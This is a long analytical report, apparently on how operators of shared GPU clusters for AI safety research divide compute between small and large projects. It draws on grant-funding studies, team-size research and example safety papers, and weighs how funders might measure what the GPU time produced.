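A market like this could make a large run very expensive. Suppose ten groups on the imaginary cluster each earn 10 credits an hour, and one wants 64 GPUs for 14 days. If the other nine keep spending all their income on the remaining 16 GPUs, the price is 90/16, or about 5.6 credits per GPU-hour, and the run costs 504 days of the group's income. If the others put off enough work to keep the price at its long-run average of 1.25, the run still costs 112 days of income. Google's managers can give a deserving team more credits, but then somebody has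 to judge the project's merit.

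## Do a few large projects produce more than many small ones?

Giving a large project extra credits or a reserved block makes sense only if its result is worth more than what small projects could have produced with the same GPU time. Operators have little direct evidence on this for safety research, so they mostly have to rely on studies of research grants and on the few safety papers that report their GPU use.

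### Diminishing returns and thresholds

Suppose an operator has 20,000 GPU-hours to give away, about as much as Tice and colleagues used to train one model. If returns diminish, each extra GPU-hour helps a project, but less than the one before. As a simple example, let a project's value equal the square root of its GPU-hours, in arbitrary units. One project with all the time would produce √20,000, or about 141 units. A hundred projects with 200 GPU-hours each would produce about 14.1 units apiece and 1,414 in total, ten times as much.

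Now suppose a result appears only if a project gets more than 15,000 GPU-hours. The single project succeeds, and the hundred small ones produce nothing. Two projects with 10,000 each would fail too.

The first model has a more general form. If value grows as GPU-hours to the power b, splitting a fixed budget equally among n projects multiplies the total value by:

n^(1 − b)

Dividing the same GPU time equally among a hundred projects produces 10 times as much as one large project when b is 0.5, and about 2.5 times as much when b is 0.8. When b is 1, project size makes no difference, and when b is above 1, a single large project produces the most.

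Evaluations mostly have diminishing returns. A team that has tested a safeguard on ten models will usually learn less from the next ten. Training from scratch is closer to a threshold, because a model whose training stops a third of the way through can't show how the finished one would behave. Many projects combine the two patterns. In *No Safe Dose*, the first of the 21 models could show nothing by itself about the effect of unsafe pictures, the second allowed a comparison, and the last few mainly made the estimates more precise.

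The minimum compute needed to study a question can also change. For example, *Alignment Pretraining* found that late training worked, so much smaller projects can now study part of its question.

A large run may fail even above the threshold. If it has a 50% chance of success, its result has to be worth 2,828 units, as much as 200 small projects produce, for the run to match the hundred small projects on average.

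### What studies of research grants found

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, estimated b for money. They studied 374 university researchers in three disciplines who won grants in 2002 from Canada's main funder of basic science. For each researcher, they compared four years of funding with four measures of impact.

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
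|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Eleven of the twelve estimates are below 1, which favours many small grants. The evidence is weaker for total citations, where none of the three estimates differs significantly from 1. Funding also explained only 3 to 28 per cent of the differences between researchers, depending on the measure and discipline.

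Results varied so much that having more researchers was valuable in itself. Fortin and Currie calculated that the best paper from a researcher with twice the average grant would get 58 per cent more citations than the best paper from a researcher with an average grant, but 14 per cent fewer than the best paper from two researchers with average grants. They see each grant holder as an experiment, so a funder that backs fewer people runs fewer experiments.

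Better researchers may win bigger grants, which would make large grants look more productive than they are. Fortin and Currie also found that researchers whose funding rose over the next four years did not publish more on average. This weakens the case for large grants, but it doesn't show that moving money between existing grant holders would help. Spreading money may help mainly by supporting people who would otherwise have no funding.

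Other studies mostly agree. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 publications, including 19 studies of grant size and performance. Seventeen found that larger grants didn't improve performance or made it worse, or that returns levelled off or diminished above some size. The other two found that larger grants went with better performance, but didn't check whether the benefit shrank as grants grew.

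The funding level at which returns diminished varied widely between studies. In one study of American medical research, labs gained only modestly from funding above about $250,000 to $300,000. In another, diminishing returns began at about $4.5 million. An operator therefore can't take a maximum award from this literature and convert it into GPU-hours.

Aagaard and colleagues also conclude that grants can be too small. In the Canadian data, impact may have stayed flat below roughly 16,000 to 25,000 Canadian dollars a year, though there were too few researchers to be sure. GPU awards could have a similar threshold, since a researcher who gets 20 GPU-hours for an experiment that needs 40 may learn nothing.

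Nearly all this evidence is observational, and much of it comes from biomedicine in North America. It also relies heavily on paper and citation counts, which are imperfect measures of success.

### The dispute over small teams

Supporters of small projects often cite *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), a preprint that covered more than 50 million papers, patents and software products. The version published in *Nature* in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covered more than 65 million.

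They measured how far a paper displaces earlier work by checking what later papers cite:

disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors obsolete scores close to 1, and one that mainly builds on them scores below 0.

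In the preprint, solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Part of this difference could arise because solo authors and teams do different kinds of science. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, accounting for subject, and nearly two-thirds of the effect remained.

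Huang and Xie (2026) dispute the whole pattern in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. Larger teams cite more references. The longer a paper's reference list, the more likely a later paper is to cite something on it, which lowers the disruption score even if the work is just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until large teams' lists were as short as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size.

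Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the original finding against earlier criticism in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reported that it held after accounting for reference length, and argued that the effect of small teams can take a decade or more to appear. But Huang and Xie found the opposite pattern in the test with deleted references, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty.

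They also propose a replacement measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores. It rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It is much better than the old measure at ranking prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones.

That test may make the new measure look better than it is, because the measure depends heavily on how often a paper is cited. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper's reference but not the paper itself, and 5 per cent of those that cite the paper also cite the reference. With 1,000 citations, the paper scores (950 − 50)/1,100 = 0.82. With 20 citations, it scores (19 − 1)/120 = 0.15. Celebrated papers and papers by large teams both get many citations. Huang and Xie show that reference counts alone can't explain their measure's success, but their main text doesn't report the same test for citation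 counts.

It is therefore still unclear whether small or large teams are more original. Team size is also only loosely related to GPU time, since three people can use 20,000 GPU-hours and twenty can write a paper without using any. The data are least informative about fields like AI. Engineering and computing were the main exceptions to the pattern Wu and colleagues found, and the study's data on papers came from journals, while computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences.

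### Why GPU time differs from money

The most direct evidence on GPUs comes from Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They collected 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences and measured each paper's computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs it reported by the chip's theoretical top speed. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the top fifth by this measure had 84 to 90 per cent of the computing power but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations.

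On average, a paper in the top fifth had 21 to 36 times as much hardware as the others and 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations. In one of the study's models, which adjusts for topic, year, conference and team size, ten times the hardware is associated with 61 per cent more citations. That corresponds to a b of about 0.2, lower than most of the estimates for Canadian grants.

Chen and colleagues measured the largest set of GPUs in each paper but not how long it ran, so eight GPUs could have run for an afternoon or for three months. Only 38.5 per cent of the papers reported both the type and number of GPUs. It would therefore be a mistake to put 0.2 into the earlier formula and conclude that a hundred small projects produce forty times as much as one large one.

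*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) also found only a modest link between the number of GPUs a paper used and its citations, but a stronger link between total computing speed and citations. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, although a few very large projects raised the average to 46.

There is also a more basic problem with applying the square-root model to GPUs. A hundred projects need a hundred sets of researchers. An economic model in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) makes this explicit by assuming that a researcher's output is:

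output = ability × funding^γ × research time^(1 − γ)

with γ less than 1. Put GPU-hours in place of funding and set γ to 0.5. If each small team and the large team all spend the same amount of time on research, the hundred small projects again produce ten times as much. But if the large team spends as much time as all hundred small teams together, the totals are equal. The entire advantage of small projects in this example comes from the additional researchers' work.

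Unlike a grant, GPU time can't pay for researchers. An open cluster gains a lot from small awards if many capable people are waiting for GPUs. But if it has only thirty active users, dividing the time into a hundred awards won't create seventy more users.

Thresholds are probably also sharper for GPU time than for grant money. A biologist who gets half the money she requested may be able to run a smaller study, hire one student instead of two or borrow equipment. A team that gets half the GPU time it requested to train a model has to train a smaller model or train for less time, and either may change the research question.

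The need to build expensive shared facilities is one argument for concentrating research money, but it is much weaker on a shared cluster. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that science often advances by building such facilities, including supercomputers. A cluster operator has already paid for the facility and only has to decide how to divide its time.

### What safety studies of different sizes could establish

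Two safety studies at opposite ends of the scale of GPU use show what extra GPU time achieves. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to solve programming problems and another to look for mistakes in its code. Their program adjusted both models' rewards during training. The share of samples in which the first model gave a wrong answer, rather than a right one or none, fell from 62 to 29 per cent. With three simpler training methods, it stayed at around 60 per cent.

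Each training run used two H100s, and the main one used a third H100 for evaluation. The four main runs took about 125 GPU-hours, not counting separate evaluations, preliminary experiments and failed jobs. The researchers write that limited computing allowed only a small number of runs, and they trained each main version from only one random starting point. Repeating each main run four more times would have taken about 500 more GPU-hours.

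O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether removing text about potentially dangerous biology from a model's training data would keep the model from learning that material. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. On questions hard to guess from the answer choices alone, the unfiltered model got 43 per cent right and the filtered ones about 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of later training meant to restore the knowledge.

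Training one such model took about 15,632 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100s. Training a filtered model and an unfiltered one for comparison would take about 31,300 GPU-hours. The computing contract for all the project's training from scratch was worth $476,000.

The table puts these two studies beside three described earlier.

| Study | GPU-hours | What it could test | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
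| *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness* | about 40 | whether a finished model carries internal signs that it recognises tests | what in training produced them |
| Agarwal and colleagues | about 125 for the main runs | whether changing rewards beat fixed ones on coding problems | whether repeat runs would agree |
| *No Safe Dose* | 2,581 for 21 models | how unsafe training pictures affect an image model's output | whether language models respond similarly |
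| O'Brien and colleagues | 15,632 per model | whether filtering keeps knowledge out of a model | whether it works on much larger models |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | about 20,000 per model | how text about AI affects a model's later behaviour | how much of the difference was chance |

The large studies could change what a model learned from the start, which testing a finished model can't do. Their results weren't necessarily more certain, since *Alignment Pretraining* had no repeat runs either. Agarwal and colleagues would have needed 500 GPU-hours for all their repeats, about 3 per cent of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one model. Giving small projects enough GPU time to repeat their main experiments looks like one of the least compute-intensive ways to make safety research more reliable.

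These five studies were chosen for convenience rather than sampled systematically. Many papers don't state their GPU time, and projects that ran out of it may never have produced a paper.

### Small projects as trials for large ones

Small and large projects often depend on each other. Before *Deep Ignorance*, researchers had fine-tuned existing models and found that safeguards added after training could usually be undone within a few hundred steps. Those studies gave O'Brien and colleagues a reason to train models from scratch on filtered data, which takes more compute. They then released the models, so others can study the effects of filtering without repeating the training. Wu and colleagues report a similar pattern across science, in which successful work by small teams becomes the basis for later success by large ones.

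Trials can also save a lot of GPU time. Suppose one in five ideas would succeed in a 20,000 GPU-hour run. If the operator picks ideas at random, each success takes 100,000 GPU-hours on average. Now suppose every idea first gets a 200 GPU-hour trial, which 80 per cent of the good ideas and 20 per cent of the bad ones pass. Half of the ideas that pass are good, so each success takes about 41,000 GPU-hours, including the trials.

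| What the trials reveal | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | GPU-hours per large success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | – | – | 100,000 |
| Useful information | 80% | 20% | 41,250 |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 102,000 |
| The opposite of the truth | 20% | 80% | 345,000 |

A small trial that proves useless wastes little GPU time, but a misleading one could do serious damage, and this is a real risk in safety research. For *Alignment Pretraining*, a small trial limited to late training would have given a misleading picture of the effect of documents about badly behaved AI systems.

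An operator could therefore make a good trial the normal route to a large award, much as UKRI does on AIRR. It could make exceptions for teams that can explain why a small experiment would give misleading results. Reviewers would have to grant these sparingly, since almost any team with a failed trial could claim that its idea works only at scale.

Trials also need a realistic budget. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the software they used to classify text for removal took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training a model. But the whole filtering process, which included a keyword search on ordinary processors, occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, about 18 per cent of the GPU time for a training run. By recording GPU-hours during a trial, a team would find a gap like this before applying for a large award.

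### A floor for small projects and a pool for large ones

Few people in this debate want only one size of project. Owen-Smith, who helped devise the original disruption measure, told The Scientist that science needs both big teams that develop existing ideas and small teams that take risks. Evans, who led the argument for small teams with Wu and Wang, compares good funding to venture capital. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, he recommends backing many small, largely separate efforts because most will fail.

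A cluster can combine the two by guaranteeing every approved researcher a modest amount of GPU time and making large projects compete for a separate pool. The guarantee, or floor, comes first because, under the square-root model, the first 200 GPU-hours for a new project add 14.1 units of value, compared with 0.7 for another 200 given to a project that already has 20,000.

The floor need not take much of the cluster. The imaginary cluster of 80 GPUs supplies 700,800 GPU-hours a year. If it had 150 researchers, as many as CAIS listed in November 2026, and each could use 1,000 GPU-hours a year without a full review, the floor would take at most 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 21% of the total.

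| Use of the year's GPU time | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 1,000 for each of 150 researchers | 150,000 | 21% |
| Six comparisons of two models, each trained on 64 GPUs for 14 days | 258,048 | 37% |
| Mid-sized projects, failed runs, maintenance and spare capacity | 292,752 | 42% |

A thousand GPU-hours would cover the main experiments by Agarwal and colleagues with four repeats and leave more than a third for preliminary work. The same amount would cover five of the 200 GPU-hour projects in earlier examples. Some researchers won't use their full share, and the operator can lend the unused time to others.

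Under the threshold model, the pool produces more when fewer projects get their full request. If three teams each need 20,000 GPU-hours and the operator has 40,000, cutting each award by a third would leave each team with about 13,300, below the 15,000 in the earlier example. Giving two teams the full amount would produce two results. Partial awards still suit evaluations better. Applicants could state the smallest award that would answer their question, and reviewers could check that figure against the trial.

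The operator should revise the sizes of the floor and the pool over time. If researchers regularly use up the floor on useful work while large projects fail, the operator should move time towards small projects. If most of the floor goes unused and good large proposals don't get time, it should move time towards large projects.

### Comparing projects on either side of the cut-off

The most useful evidence would come from comparing applicants who narrowly won GPU time with those who narrowly lost. Their proposals were about equally good, so later differences in their results are more likely to come from the GPU time. An operator could make this comparison separately for small, medium and large awards, then divide the winners' extra results by their extra GPU-hours.

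For example, suppose 100 projects that each narrowly won 1,000 GPU-hours together produce 20 more useful results than 100 that narrowly lost. That is one extra result for every 5,000 GPU-hours. If ten projects that each narrowly won 40,000 GPU-hours together produce four more than ten that narrowly lost, each extra result takes 100,000 GPU-hours. The small awards would then be the better use of GPU time unless a result from a large project was worth at least 20 from small ones.

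Lotteries would make the comparison stronger, because when UKRI draws lots among similar proposals for AIRR, some applicants win or lose only by chance. The operator would still have to follow the losing applicants and record any GPUs they obtained elsewhere. If they rented as much time as the winners received, the award could appear to have no effect.

One of the studies that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed comes fairly close to this design. It compared 458 American heart, lung and blood research grants awarded under the usual cut-off with 165 funded by the 2009 economic stimulus. The median grant was $1.87 million in the first group and $1.03 million in the second, but citation impact per million dollars was similar. This suggests that returns were roughly proportional to grant size, although the funder also selected the two groups differently.

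The largest awards would be the hardest to study because there are so few of them. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30 to 50 per cent, an operator needs about 90 winning and 90 losing applicants. An operator that makes hundreds of small awards a year could reach those numbers quickly. The 2026 AIRR budget could fund only five awards of the maximum size, so reaching 90 winners would take 18 calls with that budget.

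Operators could learn sooner by pooling their records and varying how much GPU time they give mid-sized projects. If 60 approved projects could each make good use of either 5,000 or 10,000 GPU-hours, the operator could choose by lottery which ones get 10,000, then compare results to measure what the extra 5,000 adds. Operators wouldn't learn much this way about training from scratch, because a team with half the GPU time it needs might have no finished model to compare.

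## How funders judge what the GPU time produced

It takes years to track both the applicants who received GPU time and those who didn't, so operators mostly report figures that are quicker to collect. These figures can influence allocation, because an operator that depends on a funder has a reason to favour projects that improve them.

### Papers, citations and users

In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that its cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers over its lifetime, and that the papers had received more than 4,000 citations. Seventy-seven of the papers were new that year.

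To turn this into GPU time per paper, we have to assume a cluster size. If the cluster had 80 GPUs, as CAIS listed in November 2026, it could supply at most 80 × 24 × 365 = 700,800 GPU-hours a year, or about 9,100 per new paper. The true average was probably lower, because no cluster is busy all the time and some projects never lead to a paper. With the 256 GPUs that CAIS has listed elsewhere, the maximum would be about 29,100 GPU-hours per paper. Both figures are rough, since some of the 2024 papers must have used GPU time from 2023.

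Neither figure tells us what would have happened without the cluster. Some authors would have rented GPUs or used another cluster. If s is the share of papers that would have appeared anyway, then:

GPU-hours per additional paper = total GPU-hours / (papers × (1 − s))

| Papers that would have appeared anyway | Additional papers | GPU-hours per additional paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 9,100 |
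| Half | 38.5 | 18,200 |
| Nine in ten | 7.7 | 91,000 |

CAIS would report 77 papers in all three cases. The true share is unknown but may well be above zero. One paper on CAIS's list showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to remove most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Many labs could have paid for that themselves, although the preliminary work may have cost more.

Counting papers also weights weak and important results equally. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster* page lists work on Android malware and a general method for computer vision alongside studies of deception in language models. CAIS researchers have argued that many safety benchmarks mainly track a model's general abilities, so a paper that improves a safety score may not make models safer.

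The counts aren't very reliable. In November 2026, the same page listed about 100 papers and 2,500 citations, fewer than CAIS had reported almost two years earlier. Citations rarely disappear, so the page was probably out of date. Counts can also miss papers. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Powering Discovery* counts over 90 publications that credit the university's data science cluster, but notes that nobody can identify every project the cluster contributed to.

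Connecting papers to GPU time is even harder on a general research cluster. Ohio Supercomputer Center's *By the Numbers* lists 1,045 publications and 3.1 million GPU-hours for the 2025 financial year. The center's users also consumed 331 million CPU core-hours, and the totals don't show which papers needed GPUs.

Rewarding paper counts favours an open queue with many small shares. On the imaginary cluster of 80 GPUs, the 64-GPU run uses as much time as 107 small projects. Even if only one in ten of those projects led to a paper, together they would produce about ten papers, while the large run would produce at most one. Counting users adds to this incentive, because an operator can raise the count by admitting more people and giving each of them less time.

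Papers on popular topics or by well-known authors tend to get more citations, so an operator who wanted to increase citations would probably choose merit review and back established groups. Citation counts are also a poor guide to what GPU time adds. In the language-processing papers that Chen and colleagues studied, knowing a project's total computing power did little to improve predictions of its citations.

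### How busy the cluster was

Usage figures are available much sooner than papers. The Chicago cluster collects them every night and posts them on a public dashboard. In 2026, UChicago Data Science Institute's *Utilization* reported that jobs had held 77.7 per cent of available GPU-hours in the year to date, or about 810,100 GPU-hours. That percentage excludes time when GPUs were broken or under maintenance, and including it lowers the figure to 73.5 per cent. Publishing both figures makes breakdowns harder to hide.

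Despite the page's title, these percentages measure occupancy. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Methodology* explains that a job that holds eight H100s but uses only one looks the same in Slurm's records as a job that uses all eight. The institute had not yet installed the software that measures whether the GPUs are busy. The institute also says that publications and grants matter most, but that its dashboard doesn't track them.

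The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Value Delivered* dashboard estimates that renting the same number of GPU-hours at public rates would have cost $2.7 million. The institute warns that this isn't a real saving, since anyone renting so much would negotiate discounts or change how they worked. The estimate comes to about $3.33 per GPU-hour, regardless of what the GPU did, so a training run that froze but still held 64 GPUs for a day would add about $5,100 to the total.

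Funders who reward occupancy encourage operators to lend out idle GPUs and fill gaps with small jobs. They also discourage operators from emptying nodes for a large run or keeping a few GPUs free for quick tests. Users can raise occupancy without doing any research, by running filler jobs or holding on to GPUs they have finished with.

Zachariadis and colleagues propose a measure that would expose some of this waste:

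efficiency = utilisation / occupancy

If jobs hold 80 per cent of a cluster's GPU-hours and the cluster as a whole computes at 32 per cent of its capacity, its efficiency is 0.4, which means the average assigned GPU does 40 per cent of the work it could. Three invented clusters show how efficiency can differ from occupancy.

| Cluster | Occupancy | Utilisation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 36% | 0.40 |
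| B | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| C | 10% | 9% | 0.90 |

Cluster A is the fullest, but B does more computation even though half its GPUs are unassigned. Cluster C has the highest efficiency but is almost empty. An operator could get a score like C's by turning away all but a few expert users. This is a good reason to publish occupancy as well, as Zachariadis and colleagues recommend. The operator would also have to measure the activity of the GPU's processing units rather than rely on the usual utilisation reading.

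Large training runs tend to score well on efficiency because they keep their GPUs busy for days. A researcher who spends an afternoon examining a model's internal workings may run computations for only a few minutes of that time. An operator who looked only at efficiency might reserve most of the cluster for training, even if the small projects were finding more.

Partly for this reason, the proposal pairs efficiency with at least one measure of results, though it doesn't specify which. A safety cluster could use the share of projects that answered the research question they applied with. One director told Zachariadis and colleagues that the amount of science an allocation produces is "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used".

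### Benefits per pound of public money

Economic evaluations try to value the results as well as the machine time. The best-known British figure comes from *The impact of EPSRC's investments in High Performance Computing infrastructure* (2019), in which the consultancy London Economics estimated that research computing funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council returned between £6.50 and £19.50 for every £1 of public money. The study covered two national supercomputers and a group of regional centres, mostly used for engineering and physical science.

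| | Low estimate (£ million) | High estimate (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers from research | 1,807.7 | 5,837.7 |
| Gains to companies using the machines | 906.7 | 2,858.0 |
| Savings for academics on computing | 213.3 | 213.3 |
| Training | 101.2 | 190.3 |
| Total benefit | 3,029.0 | 9,099.4 |
| Public cost | 465.9 | 465.9 |
| Benefit per £1 | 6.5 | 19.5 |

The cost includes £254.6 million for the machines and £211.3 million for the research that ran on them. Spillovers, the largest benefit, are gains to the wider economy, such as a company using a published finding to improve its products. Nobody can trace all of these, so the consultancy estimated them by multiplying the grant money spent on the research by a figure from earlier economic studies.

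That multiplier is very uncertain. Herr (2025), in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2*, evaluated a newer national supercomputer for the same consultancy. He reports that the 2019 study used a multiplier of 12.7, while his central assumption was 4.6, with a range of 1.4 to 30. He estimated a return of £8.30 per £1, with a plausible range of £4.60 to £24.10, and attributed 87 per cent of the benefit to spillovers.

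These ratios can help a government decide whether to buy a supercomputer, but they can't help an operator choose between projects. With a multiplier of 4.6, two teams with £100,000 grants would each get credit for £460,000 of spillovers, even if one discovered a serious flaw in a widely used safeguard and the other discovered nothing. Doubling a team's grant would double its estimated benefit even if its results stayed the same. An operator who used this method to rank projects would favour groups that already had large grants, and a safety researcher with no grant would appear to produce no spillovers.

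Very little of the £4.3 billion estimate depends on how good the research was. Herr's team compared citations of papers that used ARCHER2 with citations of similar papers, and valued the difference at £0.4 million, less than one ten-thousandth of the total.

The evaluation tries to exclude research that would have happened anyway, but it relies on users to estimate how much that was. On average, they thought they could do 40 per cent of their work without ARCHER2. Yet three in four strongly agreed that they couldn't do their work at all if Britain had no national supercomputer of this kind. The two questions differ, but the gap between the answers shows how much the estimate depends on the wording. Users also have an incentive to call the service essential because they get it free.

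Herr compares ARCHER2 with keeping its smaller predecessor, which is closer to the allocator's problem and more useful for deciding whether to add GPUs. He estimates that each additional £1 returned £9.50. That estimate relies on assumptions about what would have happened on the old machine, including 17 per cent fewer citations per paper. It also doesn't show whether an operator should give the next 20,000 GPU-hours to one project or a hundred.

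Comparing ratios between machines doesn't help much either. The ratios in the studies of research computing that Herr collected range from £0.90 to £37 per £1. The lowest comes from an early evaluation of a centre, before most of its benefits had arrived, and the highest from a Finnish announcement published before the full study. Zachariadis and colleagues warn that evaluators calculate the ratios in too many different ways for a fair comparison.

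### What safety funders ask of their grantees

Funders of safety research can ask about individual projects, which gives them a better chance of learning what the GPU time produced. Their published rules mostly cover research progress and contain little about computing.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, pays for cloud computing as well as salaries. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered grants for technical safety research, typically $50,000 to $5 million. But according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, it doesn't require formal written reports by default. Staff usually check in by phone or with a form, often every six months, and review progress again if a grant comes up for renewal.

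Some grantees have to write annual reports for a partner organisation that handles the money. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* advises them to spend as little time as possible on these reports, because Coefficient Giving typically doesn't see them and doesn't use them in renewal decisions. Neither page mentions GPU-hours or requires grantees to report what they did with money for computing. Individual award documents can set further rules.

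*An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis, 2018) explains that the funder asks grantees for little reporting because it backs many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few succeed on a large scale. If a grant with a 50 per cent chance of success fails, the funder learns very little from the failure alone. When a grant comes up for renewal, staff instead score the predictions they made when they first recommended it.

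A cluster operator could copy this by asking reviewers to write down the chance that each project will answer its question, then checking the predictions later. If reviewers gave 20 projects a 50 per cent chance each, about ten successes would suggest that their estimates were reasonable, while two would suggest that they had been much too optimistic. This would show how well reviewers predict success, but not whether the successful projects needed the cluster.

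Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call offers computing access and credits for using companies' models, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. Under its *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026), teams submit an annual narrative and financial report. Money for later years depends on progress towards the goals in their own proposals, and this condition sets no target for GPU use.

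The British government's fund supervises its grantees most closely. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, says that the fund pays grantees monthly in arrears, provided they report on agreed milestones. The rule does not specify whether a milestone can concern GPU use.

Milestones suit projects that can get GPUs when they need them. A team waiting for eight nodes to empty could miss a milestone because of the queue, even if its research was going well. Payment in arrears is also difficult for teams renting a large block of GPUs. At Chicago's average of $3.33 per GPU-hour, the 64-GPU run would cost about $71,700, which the team might owe before the grant money arrived. The institute can pay in advance in exceptional cases, and its cloud credits could also help.

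### Following up applicants who lost

None of these reports shows what the same researchers would have done without the grant. Rejected applicants are the obvious people to ask. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Alignment Project received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded would be a good starting point, since their ideas had already passed the first stage.

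To assess what the award changed, an evaluator would need to ask the applicants who won and those who lost the same questions at the same time, perhaps two years after the decision. The questions would cover whether the project went ahead, how many GPU-hours it used, where those hours came from, and what it found. Applicants who lost might have rented GPUs, joined another team, studied a smaller model or given up.

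Missing replies can make the comparison between funded projects and unsuccessful applicants unreliable. Suppose 30 of the 60 funded projects produced a useful result, a rate of 50 per cent. Only 25 of the 41 unsuccessful applicants reply, and ten of them report a useful result. The rate for all 41 could then be anywhere from 24 per cent, if none of the other 16 had a useful result, to 63 per cent, if all of them did.

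| What happened to the 16 who didn't reply | Success rate without funding | Apparent effect of funding |
|---|---|---|
| None had a useful result | 24% | +26 percentage points |
| Same rate as those who replied | 40% | +10 percentage points |
| All had a useful result | 63% | −13 percentage points |

The data would therefore be consistent with a large benefit or even harm. An evaluator could narrow the range by searching for the missing applicants' papers and code. Asking every applicant, before the decision, for permission to contact them later would be easier. A small payment for replying would also help.

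Zachariadis and colleagues recommend that British clusters record an anonymous reason for every rejection, as part of a common data standard that would cost about £140,000 to set up. These reasons would help an evaluator choose which rejected applicants to compare with the successful ones. An applicant rejected for lack of GPUs resembles the successful applicants far more than one whose program didn't work.

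Among shortlisted applicants, the winners probably had better proposals, so it would be fairer to compare projects that scored just above the cut-off with those just below it. This requires the operator to keep reviewers' original scores and record every case where staff overruled them. If staff moved a promising project above the cut-off, its later success might reflect their good judgement rather than its GPU time.

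### Drawing lots within tiers

If an operator chooses among close proposals by lottery, as UKRI does on AIRR, an evaluator has to compare winners and losers within the same tier. In the example below, an operator draws lots in two tiers and gives the top tier better odds. GPU time has no effect, so 60 per cent of top-tier projects and 20 per cent of middle-tier projects produce a useful result whether they win or lose.

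| Tier | Winners | Winners with a useful result | Losers | Losers with a useful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Middle | 15 | 3 | 35 | 7 |
| Both together | 55 | 27 (49%) | 45 | 13 (29%) |

Combining the tiers makes GPU time appear to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but only because the winners include more top-tier projects.

A lottery in the middle tier doesn't measure the effect of GPU time on top-tier projects, which are certain to get it. Few operators would want to refuse an excellent project for an experiment, but they could choose the order in which these projects start by lottery. If 40 teams qualify and the cluster can serve 20 each quarter, 20 would start at once and the other 20 three months later. The evaluator would compare the two groups' results just before the second group starts.

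This adds little burden for the operator, because some teams have to wait anyway. It works best for evaluations and fine-tuning, where three months is long enough to get a result. It would miss benefits that take longer to appear. Teams in the second group might also put off work they would otherwise have done on rented GPUs, which would make the cluster look more useful than it is.

### Rating the results

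A comparison also needs a better measure of outcomes than the number of papers. An operator could ask experts to read a short account of each project's results and judge whether the project answered its question, how strong the evidence is, and whether the results should change what other researchers or AI developers do. The experts shouldn't know which projects won GPU time, so someone would have to remove acknowledgements and cluster names first. In a small field, the experts may still recognise the work.

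Experts often disagree about proposals, and they may disagree about results too. This matters less for an evaluation than for choosing projects, because the evaluator needs only the average for each group. Suppose projects receive ratings from one to five stars, and the ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one star. With 60 winners and 60 losers, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

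√(1/60 + 1/60) = 0.18 stars

A difference of half a star would then be nearly three times the standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. But the same ratings might be far too inconsistent to show which of two individual projects was better. Adding more ratings also won't remove the bias if experts consistently prefer large or fashionable projects.

Funders should credit negative findings too. If a team shows convincingly that a promising safeguard doesn't work, other teams can avoid using GPU time on it, but the result may never appear in a paper. Funders can help by setting milestones that a team can meet whatever it finds, such as "train both models and publish the comparison". A milestone like "reduce misaligned answers by ten per cent" gives the team a reason to keep adjusting the experiment until it reaches the target.

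To tell a useful negative result from a failed experiment, the operator can ask each team to write down its question, main measurement and planned number of runs before it starts. Experts can then check whether the experiment could have detected an effect. A team that stops after a failed pilot and returns its remaining GPU-hours deserves some credit, although it has less to publish.

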